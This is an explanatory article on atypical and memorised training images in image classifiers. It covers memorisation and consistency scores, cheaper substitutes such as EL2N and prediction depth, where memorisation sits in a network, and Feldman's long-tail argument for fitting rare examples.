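# Atypical training examples in image classifiers: how they are identified, and whether down-weighting them improves accuracy

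## What atypical training images are and why networks fit them last

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bird" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic. A network's output depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, of which there are often millions. Training sets the weights using pictures that already have labels.

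An atypical training image is one whose label a network trained on the rest of the training set would usually fail to predict. It may be the only ostrich among thousands of garden birds, a blurred shape that could be either of two things, or a cat mislabelled "dog". A network trained without a typical image would usually still predict its label, because the set contains many similar images with that label.

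Networks normally end up fitting both sorts, and researchers disagree about whether they should. Some argue that fitting atypical images lets a classifier handle rare images it sees later. Others argue that some atypical images reduce accuracy on ordinary ones and should get less weight in training. Still others would give hard images more weight, because a network that already handles the easy ones has little left to learn from them.

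### How training works

For each picture, the network computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A loss function then measures the error. This is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the recorded label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The loss is calculated the same way even if the recorded label is wrong.

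Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training images small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ is its label. The gradient of this average is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats, usually using a small random batch of images for each step. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Every image counts equally in the average, with a share of $1/n$. Down-weighting an image means multiplying its term by a number below one, or by zero to remove it.

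Training accuracy is the fraction of training images for which the trained network predicts the recorded label. Test accuracy is the same fraction for images not used in training, and it is the measure that matters to a user.

Four public datasets recur in research on atypical images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as labelled subsets of a collection of 80 million tiny images. ImageNet is much larger, and its common version comes from an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and gave each one a single label, so a photograph of a dog on a sofa is labelled as only one thing. For the Street View House Numbers set (SVHN), Netzer, Wang and colleagues cropped digits from street photographs. Their paper,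 *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, estimates that people read about 98% of the test digits correctly.

| Dataset | Pictures | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32-pixel animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32-pixel animals, plants, people, objects and scenes | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet (2012) | Photographs of many sizes | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 (validation set) |
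| SVHN | 32×32-pixel digits | 10 | 73,257, plus 531,131 easier extras | 26,032 |

### Adversarial training

A change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make an ordinarily trained network give the wrong answer. Adversarial training is the standard defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems:

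$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner problem is the attack, which searches for the change $\delta$, within a set $S$ of allowed changes, that raises the loss on image $x$ the most. A common choice of $S$ lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255 of its range. The outer problem is ordinary training on the altered images. The average is over the data distribution $D$, which in practice means the training set.

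Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Each round changes every pixel by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and $\Pi$ then returns the result to the allowed range. After several rounds, the training procedure updates the weights once, using the altered images with their original labels, and moves on to the next batch.

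Adversarially trained networks are tested for both clean accuracy, which is measured on unaltered images, and adversarial accuracy, which is measured on images that an attack has altered. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used adversarial training on CIFAR-100 with a mid-sized network, ResNet18. It reached over 99% clean and 85% adversarial accuracy on the training set, but 57% and 22% on the test set. A network trained this way still fits odd images, and it also has to fit a whole neighbourhood around each of them.

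### Why a near-perfect fit means memorised labels

The gap between training and test accuracy is evidence of memorisation. High training accuracy alone is not, since a network that had learned the general rule perfectly would also score 100%. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) makes this precise. It defines a training image's memorisation score as how much more often a network classifies the image correctly when trained with it than when trained without it. Averaged over the training set, the "with" terms give the training accuracy, and the "without" terms give the expected test accuracy, because an image the network never saw is in effect a test image. The mean memorisation score therefore equals the expected gap, on average over possible training sets.

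Published accuracies allow a rough estimate of how much networks memorise. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a small version of the Inception network on CIFAR-10. Without random cropping or other aids, it scored 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set, which implies a mean memorisation score of about 0.14. If every score were either zero or one, about 7,000 of the 50,000 training images would be memorised. A larger Inception network trained on ImageNet, also without aids, scored 99.53% on the training set and 59.80% on the test set, which implies a mean of about 0.40. These are rough estimates from single results, and they give the total amount of memorisation but not which images are memorised.

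In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, leaving no real pattern to learn, and kept the training settings unchanged. The small Inception network still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, with more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories, training accuracy reached 95.2%. Training took longer than on true labels, but only by a small constant factor. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, while test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. A network can therefore learn the real pattern and memorise the exceptions at the same time.

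The result undermined a textbook account in which networks do well on new images because something keeps them simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the reasoning that if the networks were effectively simple, they should have had high training error on random labels. Even with two standard methods for discouraging complexity, weight decay (which penalises large weights) and dropout (which blanks out random parts of the network during training), the ImageNet network fitted 91% of its random labels.

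Random-label experiments remain in use because they isolate memorisation. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same randomly labelled copy of CIFAR-10. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they grew more confident and disagreed more. Networks trained on true labels largely agreed on unseen images. Attri and Guth also counted the passes through the training set that a network needed to reach 95% training accuracy. The count followed $a + b/n$, where $n$ is the number of training images. The limit $a$ was about 10 passes for true labels and 35 for random ones, and $b$ was close to 75,000 for both. This gives roughly 12 passes for true labels and 36 for random ones at 50,000 images, and roughly 34 and 59 at 3,125 images.

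It is odd that the count falls as the set grows, because one random label carries no information about another. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) had found instead that the time to memorise noisy data rose with the size of the set. The two studies used different networks, kinds of noise and stopping points, and Attri and Guth ran each setting only once. A likely explanation is spare capacity, since Attri and Guth's timing results come from a fairly wide network, and they too found that random labels require wider networks as the set grows. Both studies agree that arbitrary labels take longer to fit than true ones.

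In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that "memorisation" has no widely adopted definition and that many papers use it to mean simply "fitting". The two differ for typical images, which a network fits without having to memorise anything.

### Three kinds of atypical image

Even without randomly assigned labels, real datasets contain images whose labels a network could not learn to predict from the other images. Feldman and Zhang (2020) note in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that networks usually fit even images with no discernible feature of their class. An image can be atypical for three reasons.

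- **Rare but correct.** An ostrich stands in dry grass, with a long bare neck, long legs and no visible wings. The label "bird" is right, but hardly any other bird in the set looks like this.
- **Ambiguous.** A dark shape with spread wings crosses a plain blue sky. It is a bird and its label says so, but at 32×32 pixels it could as well be an airplane. Xu and colleagues show a similar case from CIFAR-100, a plate that looks very much like an apple.
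- **Mislabelled.** A clear photograph of a cat carries the label "dog". Nothing about the picture is unusual, and the error lies entirely in the record.

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) sorted CIFAR-10 images by how many layers a network needs before its answer settles, both with the image in the training set and with it held out. Small garden birds were easiest. When birds against a blue sky or mislabelled images were held out, the network settled early on an answer that did not match the label. It was uncertain about ostriches when they were held out, but easily connected them with other birds once it had the label. Unclear photographs and members of rare sub-groups were difficult whether or not they were in the training set.

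Some images fit more than one of these kinds. A network's error on a held-out image is not enough to identify which kind it is, so separating rare images from wrong labels takes further evidence. The distinction matters when deciding what to do with an image, because training on an ostrich can help a network recognise other ostriches, while a cat labelled "dog" gives it no correct information about dogs.

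### Why the odd images come last

Arpit and colleagues trained small networks for a single epoch from 100 different starting points. When they used real images, the networks classified many correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, the differences between examples were no larger than expected by chance. Some real images are reliably easy because they share simple patterns with others. When they randomised some of the labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as it fitted the randomised labels.

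A toy model shows why. It is an invented illustration and reports no published result. Let an image be a vector $x$ and the classifier a weight vector $w$ that starts at zero. A positive value of $w\cdot x$ means "bird" and a negative value means "airplane". There are 100 training images, all labelled "bird", so $w\cdot x$ is also the image's margin, the amount by which the classifier favours the recorded label. The loss is logistic, $\log(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$, which is cross-entropy for two classes. Ninety-nine images equal the same unit vector $u$, and the odd one equals a unit vector $v$ at right angles to it. (Airplanes at $-u$ would push the weights the same way as the birds at $u$, so the model can leave them out.)

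Each image pushes $w$ along its own vector with a force of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the right label. At the start $p$ is one half for every image, and the average push is

$$\frac{1}{100}\left(99\cdot\tfrac12\,u + \tfrac12\,v\right) = 0.495\,u + 0.005\,v.$$

The gradient along the shared direction starts out 99 times as large as the gradient along the odd one. With steps of size one, the 99 common images pass a margin of 2 (a probability of 88%) after 8 steps, while the odd image needs about 840. At step 8, the odd image's correct label has a probability of only about 51%. The odd image is eventually fitted because no other image's gradient opposes its own, which shrinks only as the image is fitted.

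Deep networks are not linear in this way, but related behaviour appears in deep linear models, which stack several linear layers. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes earlier work in which such models, trained with squared error, learned the strongest correlations between input and output first and the noisy ones late. The toy model cannot reproduce Attri and Guth's finding that unrelated images speed up one another's memorisation, because when an image is at right angles to all the others, training on the others does not help the model fit it.

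Now let the odd image resemble the other class. Replace $v$ by $-0.5u + 0.866v$, still of length one and still labelled "bird", but lying partly on the airplane side. Its margin at first changes at the rate

$$\tfrac12\big(0.99\cdot(-0.5) + 0.01\cdot 1\big) \approx -0.24.$$

The minus sign means that training at first lowers this image's margin, because the 99 common bird images move the weights along $u$ and this image points half the other way. The image's own contribution to the update, the second term, is about fifty times too small to offset this. With a step size of one, the margin falls to about −1.6 near step 70, where the classifier gives the recorded label a probability of only 17%. By then the common images have small losses and contribute only small gradients, so the atypical image's margin begins to rise. It becomes positive a little after step 500. The image is atypical because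 the classifier would never have labeled it correctly without training on it.

The same dip and recovery occur in real networks. Baldock and colleagues gave random labels to 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images and tracked a VGG16 network's accuracy on them. The network first assigned these images to their original classes and only later learned the false labels. If training stops during the dip, the network's predictions differ from the labels on such images. This corrects the cat labeled "dog" but misclassifies the bird that looks like an airplane.

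## Scores that identify atypical images

The odd image in the toy model was designed to be atypical, but in a real dataset researchers have to measure how poorly the other images predict each image's label. The most direct measure is Feldman's memorisation score.

### Memorisation and influence

Let $T$ be the training set, $T^{\setminus i}$ the same set without image $i$, and $A(T)$ the network that results from training on $T$. Starting weights and batches are random, so each run on the same set gives a somewhat different network, and $A(T)$ stands for a random draw. In this notation, the memorisation score is

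$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(T)}[h(x_i)=y_i]\;-\Pr_{h\sim A(T^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

If the score is near 1, networks predict the recorded label only when they have trained on the image. A score near 0 usually means that networks can learn the label from the rest of the training set. It can also mean that networks get the image wrong even after training on it. A low score therefore identifies a typical image only if the network fits its training set.

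Feldman and Zhang make the same comparison for test images. The influence of training image $i$ on test image $x'_j$, with label $y'_j$, is

$$\mathrm{infl}(i,j)=\Pr_{h\sim A(T)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]\;-\Pr_{h\sim A(T^{\setminus i})}[h(x'_j)=y'_j].$$

An influence of 0.2 means that including the training image raises the probability of a correct answer on the test image by 20 percentage points. Influence is negative if including the training image makes a correct answer less likely. Memorisation is the influence of an image on itself.

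### Estimating the scores from random subsets

Applying these definitions directly would require far too many training runs. Each run gives one right or wrong answer per image, so estimating a probability with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs. For $\sigma = 0.1$, that is about 100 runs with each image left out, or five million runs for a set of 50,000. Based on the timings Feldman and Zhang give, their CIFAR-100 network, ResNet50, took about four hours to train on one graphics processor, so five million runs would take more than 2,000 years of processor time.

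Feldman and Zhang's solution is to leave out many images at once. They train each network on a new random 70% of the training set. They can then use every network to score every image, because each network was trained either with that image or without it. The estimated score for image $i$ is the average accuracy on $i$ of the networks trained with it minus that of the networks trained without it. They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet.

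Suppose that, of 2,000 networks, 1,400 trained on a particular image and 1,386 of them classify it correctly. The other 600 did not train on it, and 90 of them classify it correctly. The estimate is

$$\frac{1386}{1400}-\frac{90}{600}=0.99-0.15=0.84.$$

The standard error here is about 0.015, and nearly all of it comes from the smaller group of 600.

Feldman and Zhang also prove an error bound that holds for any dataset and training procedure. With $K$ networks, and with $p$ as the smaller of the fraction included and the fraction left out (0.3 in this case), the expected squared error is at most

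$$\frac{1}{pK}+\frac{1}{(1-p)K}+\frac{e^{-pK/16}}{2}.$$

The last term is negligible at these sizes. The bound is about 0.0012 for 4,000 networks and 0.0024 for 2,000, so typical errors are at most 0.035 and 0.049. Actual errors are smaller for most images, because networks get those images right, or wrong, almost every time, and their results therefore vary less than the bound allows. The number of networks needed no longer depends on the number of images.

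The method estimates the average memorisation score over random 70% subsets of the training data, which differs slightly from the original definition. Larger subsets would bring the estimate closer to the original but would leave fewer networks trained without a given image. Networks trained on 70% of CIFAR-100 scored 72.3% on the test set, against about 76% for networks trained on all of it, so the accuracies measured without the image are a few points too low on average and the memorisation scores are slightly too high.

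Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, compared the shortcut, using 250 networks each trained on half the data, with real leave-one-out training for 150 CIFAR-100 images. Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.71. This probably understates the agreement, because they trained only one network without each image, which makes the leave-one-out scores very noisy.

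Even with subsampling, computing the scores took about 16,000 processor-hours for CIFAR-100 and about 800,000 for ImageNet, based on Feldman and Zhang's timings. They published the scores, and many later studies use them instead of computing their own.

### The consistency score

The memorisation score is for one size of training set. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, ask how much data a network needs before it classifies a held-out image correctly. Their consistency profile gives the expected accuracy on an image as a function of $n$, the number of other images in training:

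$$C_n(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\Pr[f(x;D)=y]\big]$$

Here $D$ is a random set of $n$ training images that excludes $(x,y)$, and $f(\cdot\,;D)$ is a network trained on it. The consistency score, or C-score, is the average of the profile over $n$. Jiang and colleagues estimated it for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by training 2,000 networks at each subset size from 10% to 90% of the training set, in steps of 10%. For ImageNet they had enough compute for only one size, 70%.

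A typical image has a high C-score because even a small subset of the training data contains several images like it. The lowest-scoring images stay near the bottom at every subset size, and networks trained on 90% of the data sometimes do worse than random guessing on them. More data can make a correct classification of an ambiguous image less likely, because the network becomes more confident in the pattern that the image breaks. Jiang and colleagues compare this to children who start saying "goed" after learning the regular past tense.

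At any one training-set size, the C-score is the second term of the memorisation score. The first term is close to 1 when networks fit their training set, so the consistency at that size is then roughly one minus the memorisation score. In the worked example, the consistency at 70% is 0.15, and one minus the memorisation score is 0.16. The approximation fails when networks often misclassify the image even after training on it. If 30% of the networks trained with an image and 10% of those trained without it classify it correctly, its consistency is 0.1 but its memorisation score is only 0.2. Selecting images for low consistency would therefore include this image, but selecting for high memorisation would not.

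Averaging over training-set sizes also spreads out the images' scores. With little data most hard images score near zero, and with a lot of data most easy ones score near one, so a single size separates only some of the images well. The size whose ranking best matched the average was 30% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and 40% to 50% for CIFAR-100. The averaged ranking is very stable, with a rank correlation of 0.9996 on CIFAR-10 between two independent sets of 1,000 networks per size. About 64 networks per size, or 576 in all, were enough to match this ranking well.

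### Typical images are learned first

The toy model implied that a network fits images with many similar neighbours early and isolated ones late. Jiang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by grouping the training images by C-score and tracking a ResNet-18's accuracy on each group over 200 epochs. They first used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, which takes small steps on random batches. Accuracy rose quickly on the groups with high C-scores. On the lowest-scoring group, it barely improved while the step size was large and was still below 20% at epoch 50.

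With Adam, a popular alternative to SGD that adapts the step size during training, the network generally learned the groups in the same order, but the low-scoring groups lagged less and the network converged sooner. Test accuracy was 92.97% with Adam and 95.14% with SGD. Jiang and colleagues suggest that SGD delays learning of the exceptions, which lets the network first build better representations from the strong regularities. The two methods differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot establish that this delay caused the difference in accuracy.

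The order in which a network learns these groups depends partly on their size. There are far more high-scoring images than low-scoring ones, so Jiang and colleagues cut every group to about 400 images and trained again. Many of the learning curves now overlapped. The network learned the lowest-scoring group faster than before, passing 30% accuracy on it near epoch 50, and learned the high-scoring groups more slowly because they had lost many of the images that supported them. The highest and lowest groups remained clearly apart, which the researchers think is likely because the most regular images all resemble one another while the least regular ones are odd in many different ways.

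### Cheaper substitutes

If typical images come first, the course of a single training run should reveal roughly which images are atypical. Jiang and colleagues tried several measures of learning speed. The best was cumulative confidence, which is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label, averaged over the epochs so far:

$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e(y\mid x)$$

On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between confidence during training and the C-score peaked at about 0.9, even though the C-score is based on images the network has never trained on and confidence is measured on images it has. Distances between images were much less useful. When Jiang and colleagues scored each image by its closeness to others in raw pixel values, the rank correlation with the C-score never exceeded about 0.15.

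Kozal and colleagues also measure learning speed, recording the training step after which a network never misclassifies the image again. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with their subsampling estimate but only a moderate correlation with the 150 leave-one-out scores. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses cumulative sample loss, the average cross-entropy over all epochs. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence, a few epochs in which the network is confidently wrong affect this score more than they would affect an average of confidences.

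A forgetting event occurs when a network misclassifies a training image that it classified correctly at an earlier check. An image's forgetting score is the number of these events during a training run. The score's correlation with the C-score was slightly weaker than that of cumulative confidence and took more epochs to peak. One reason is that a network cannot forget an image it has not yet learned, so early in training a very hard image and a very easy one can both have a score of zero.

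The early error norm, EL2N, is the length of the gap between the network's probabilities and the recorded label a few epochs into training. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, designed it to choose images for data pruning and define it as

$$\mathrm{EL2N}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_t(x)-y\rVert_2,$$

where $p_t(x)$ is the list of class probabilities at training step $t$, and $y$ is a list with a one for the recorded class and zeros elsewhere. Take three classes, with the first as the recorded one. Probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) give an error of (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05), whose length is about 0.12. Probabilities of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) give (−0.9, 0.8, 0.1), whose length is about 1.21. The maximum is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, for a network that is certain of one wrong class.

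EL2N estimates the length of an image's gradient, which limits how much the image can affect training on other images. In one training step, removing an image can change the progress on any other image by at most a constant times that length. Paul and colleagues found that the error norm approximates the length well after a few epochs. An image with a small gradient therefore has little effect on the others, but an image with a large one may also have little effect if other gradients cancel it. The expectation in the formula is over random training runs, and Paul and colleagues average ten. Scores from a single network performed worse.

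Baldock and colleagues sorted the bird images by prediction depth, which is computed from the layers of a single trained network. They record each layer's output for every training image. At each layer, they classify an image by a vote among the 30 training images whose outputs are most similar to its own. The image's prediction depth is the first layer at which the vote matches the network's final prediction and keeps matching at every later layer. The depth is zero if the votes match from the raw pixels onward.

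Prediction depth is defined by the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction matches the recorded label. Networks trained on different subsets mostly predict the same class for held-out images with a shallow depth, but that class can differ from the label, so a cat labelled "dog" can have both a shallow depth and a C-score near zero. Depth alone is therefore a poor substitute for the C-score, but the two together can separate images that are hard for different reasons.

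Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss bends when the pixels change slightly. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024) estimate it in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* by adding a small random pattern to an image and measuring how much the gradient with respect to the pixels changes. They repeat this for several patterns and average the squared change over the epochs of a single training run. If a network has learned a separate small region around one exceptional image, the loss should be strongly curved there.

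Garg and colleagues compared the result with Feldman and Zhang's published scores and found a cosine similarity of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures can mislead because cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers. Two unrelated lists of uniform random numbers between zero and one would have a similarity of about 0.75. The comparison is still somewhat informative, because an older curvature measure, computed only at the end of training, reached no more than 0.17 on CIFAR-100.

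Curvature also identified pairs of duplicate images with different labels, which the published memorisation scores had missed. Of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature, 36 belonged to pairs of this kind, labelled, for example, "girl" and "baby". Garg and colleagues suggest that Feldman and Zhang's networks did not train long enough to memorise these pairs, and that duplicates interfere with scores based on leaving images out.

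Arithmetic supports the second explanation. A network trained on both copies can classify only one correctly, so its accuracy on each averages 50%. In a random 70% subset that contains the "girl" copy, the "baby" copy is also present about 70% of the time. The "with" accuracy is then about 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, and the memorisation score cannot exceed that. Such a pair therefore never reaches the top of the ranking, even though its labels contradict each other.

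*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) describes another substitute, a score that needs only one saved copy of a network and also works for images outside the training set. A high score means that the training set covers the region around the image well. On CIFAR-100, the score falls as the memorisation score rises.

### What the scores depend on

All of these scores depend on the network as well as the image. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a picture with a red lake and a purple forest, which is an outlier for most networks but could be ordinary for one that uses only shades of grey.

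Scores differ little between common network designs. Jiang and colleagues compared C-scores computed on CIFAR-10 with an Inception network to scores from ResNet-18, VGG-11 and VGG-16, and found rank correlations above 0.91 in every case. Feldman and Zhang found strong agreement on CIFAR-100 between ResNet50, ResNet18, Inception and DenseNet, with larger differences where the networks' accuracies differed more. These are all convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, so the agreement may not extend to other designs. Baldock and colleagues found that prediction depths agreed better between two convolutional networks than between a convolutional network and a plain fully connected one.

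Network size affects memorisation scores more. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) estimated these scores for networks of increasing size, using 400 random subsets of the training data for each. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose from ResNet-8 to ResNet-20, then fell slightly as the networks grew to ResNet-110. The score is the accuracy on an image when it is included in training minus the accuracy when it is excluded. Up to 20 layers, accuracy on included images grew faster than accuracy on excluded ones. In larger networks, accuracy on included images had reached about 100% and could not rise, while accuracy on excluded images continued to improve. On ImageNet, the networks never fitted the whole training set, and the average score rose throughout.

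As networks grew, more images had scores close to 0 and more had scores close to 1, which the average does not show. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 images by how their scores changed from the smallest network to the largest, ignoring changes below a set tolerance.

| Change in memorisation score with network size | Share of images (tolerance 0.05) | Share of images (tolerance 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
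| Roughly constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Rises | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Falls | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Rises, then falls | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

These counts do not support Lukasik and colleagues' summary that larger networks memorise most images less, and the shares depend heavily on the tolerance. The kinds of image in each group are more informative. Images with constant scores were mostly easy. Those with falling scores, or scores that rose and then fell, looked hard but correctly labelled, which suggests that a larger network can learn to predict them from the other images. Those with rising scores were often mislabelled or showed more than one object, such as a bee on a sunflower. These descriptions are judgements from looking at examples, but they fit the idea that increasing a network's capacity does not make a wrong label predictable.

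Cumulative confidence and prediction depth take less compute than repeated training. Both correlate well with the scores from repeated training, but neither had the two peaks near 0 and 1 that the memorisation scores had. They are suitable for ranking images within one network and dataset, but unreliable for counting how many images a network memorises or for comparing networks of different sizes.

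An image's score also depends on the other classes in the dataset. Kozal and colleagues trained networks on the first 10, 20, 50 and 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and scored images from the same 10 classes each time. Scores rose as classes were added, but so did the total number of training images. The average score was above 0.4 for networks trained on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and below 0.2 for networks trained on the same number of images from CIFAR-10, half of that dataset. Kozal and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since a network that must separate more classes has to rely on more general features. A simpler factor is that with more classes, there are more ways to misclassify a held-out image.

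Researchers who describe images as "memorised" must choose a cut-off score. Feldman and Zhang use 0.25 when they look for influential pairs, and they report that about 32% of ImageNet has a score of at least 0.3. Kozal and colleagues call the 0.25 threshold "rather arbitrary", but they found the same general trends when they repeated their own experiments with cut-offs of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The cut-off still determines how many images researchers remove in a removal experiment, and so how large an effect they can find.

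The cut-off for influence, 0.15, is better justified. CIFAR-100 has five million pairs of a training and a test image with the same label, so some influence estimates will be large by chance. With 2,000 networks, the standard error of an estimate is at most about 0.024, so up to roughly 100 pairs with no real influence could exceed 0.1, but practically none would exceed 0.15. Feldman and Zhang tested the choice by running the whole selection twice with separate sets of 2,000 networks. They found 1,095 pairs in one run and 1,062 in the other, and about 82% of the pairs from each run also appeared in the other.

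### Where in the network memorisation happens

Feldman and Zhang also tried another way to save time, without success. They trained one ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100 and stored the output of its second-to-last layer for every image. They then trained only a new last layer, 4,000 times, on random 70% subsets of these stored outputs. This was 720 times faster than training whole networks, but only 38 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when whole networks were trained.

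The last layer has more than 200,000 weights, so it did not lack capacity. But the earlier layers had already trained on every image, including those withheld from a given new last layer. They had placed the atypical images close to others with the same recorded label, so a new last layer could classify them correctly without training on them. Test accuracy fits this explanation. The new last layers reached 75.8%, nearly the same as the original network, while whole networks trained on 70% of the data reached 72.3%. Most of the memorisation must therefore happen before the last layer, though the experiment does not show where.

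Baldock and colleagues took the large prediction depths of hard and mislabelled images as a sign that early layers learn general patterns and later layers memorise. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested that view in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* They trained networks to fit CIFAR-10 with wrong labels on 10% of the training images, then reset one layer at a time to its state from an earlier epoch. Resetting the final layers had little effect on accuracy for the mislabelled images.

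Maini and colleagues also reset single layers to their random starting weights and retrained them on correctly labelled images only, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly 100% of the mislabelled images their false labels, although the new weights had not been trained on those images. The other layers must have held enough information to produce the false labels. When accuracy does not return, the test is inconclusive, because the retrained layer may have settled on a different solution. They repeated the test without false labels, treating images with C-scores below 0.5 as atypical, and accuracy on those images returned whichever layer was retrained.

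Tests on single neurons gave a different result. Maini and colleagues switched off the most important neurons for an image one by one until the network's answer changed. In convolutional layers they switched off whole channels, each the output of one filter. The answer changed after an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones, and these neurons were scattered over many layers. A low count does not prove that those few neurons store the label, because the image may instead lie close to the boundary between classes, where a smaller disturbance is enough to change the answer. Baldock and colleagues found that images with large prediction depths do lie closer to this boundary.

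A different method gives some support to both sides. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every ImageNet training image a second, random label. They trained a small extra layer to predict this label from the network's internal outputs, without letting this task change the network. In a vision transformer, which does not rely on convolutional filters, almost none of the random labels were predictable after the first layer, but about 70% were at the end of the network. Information that singles out individual images thus becomes easier to read in later layers. This is compatible with Maini and colleagues' result, because a label can become readable late in the network even if weights throughout the network helped to produce it.

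Maini and colleagues also showed that training can direct memorisation to chosen neurons. They kept some neurons active for all images and assigned each image a few extra neurons that were active only when that image was in the batch. After training on CIFAR-10 with 10% false labels, they switched off all the extra neurons. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 3.1% on the mislabelled training images and from 99.9% to 90.8% on the correctly labelled ones. Most of the supposedly correctly labelled images that the network now got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or in fact mislabelled.

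## The case for fitting atypical images: rare test images depend on them

Memorising one image's label can improve accuracy on other images that share the label. Feldman's long-tail theory explains memorisation on this basis. According to the theory, a classifier must memorise labels, including some that turn out to be useless, to come close to the best achievable accuracy on many realistic datasets.

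### Subpopulations seen only once

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, groups of similar images that share a label. The class "bird" might contain garden birds on branches, gulls against the sky and ostriches in grass. A subpopulation need not match any category a person would name, because similarity depends on the features the network uses. A few subpopulations are common, and the great many rare ones form the "long tail". Feldman's evidence for this distribution includes object counts from SUN, a collection of labelled scenes, in which a few kinds of object are common and most are rare. Similarly, within a class such as "bus" or "person", a few combinations of visible parts are common and most are rare.

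The theory assumes that a learner cannot reliably label a subpopulation until it has seen an image from it, and that the learner does not know in advance how common each subpopulation is. A training set will then contain many singletons, which are the only images from their subpopulations. A network can fit a singleton only by memorising its label. Whether memorising helps depends on how often the subpopulation appears again.

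A simplified case gives a sense of the scale. Suppose half of all images come from common subpopulations and the other half from 10,000 rare ones, each with a probability of 1/20,000. The training set has 20,000 images. The expected number of rare subpopulations with exactly one training image is

$$10{,}000\times 20{,}000\times\frac{1}{20{,}000}\times\Big(1-\frac{1}{20{,}000}\Big)^{19{,}999}\approx 3{,}679.$$

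These 3,679 subpopulations cover about 18.4% of test images. About as many rare subpopulations never appear in training, and the remaining 2,642 or so appear at least twice. With ten equally common classes, a network that does not fit the singletons and guesses at random on their subpopulations gets 90% of those test images wrong. Its overall accuracy is about 16.6 points lower than that of a network that memorises the singletons.

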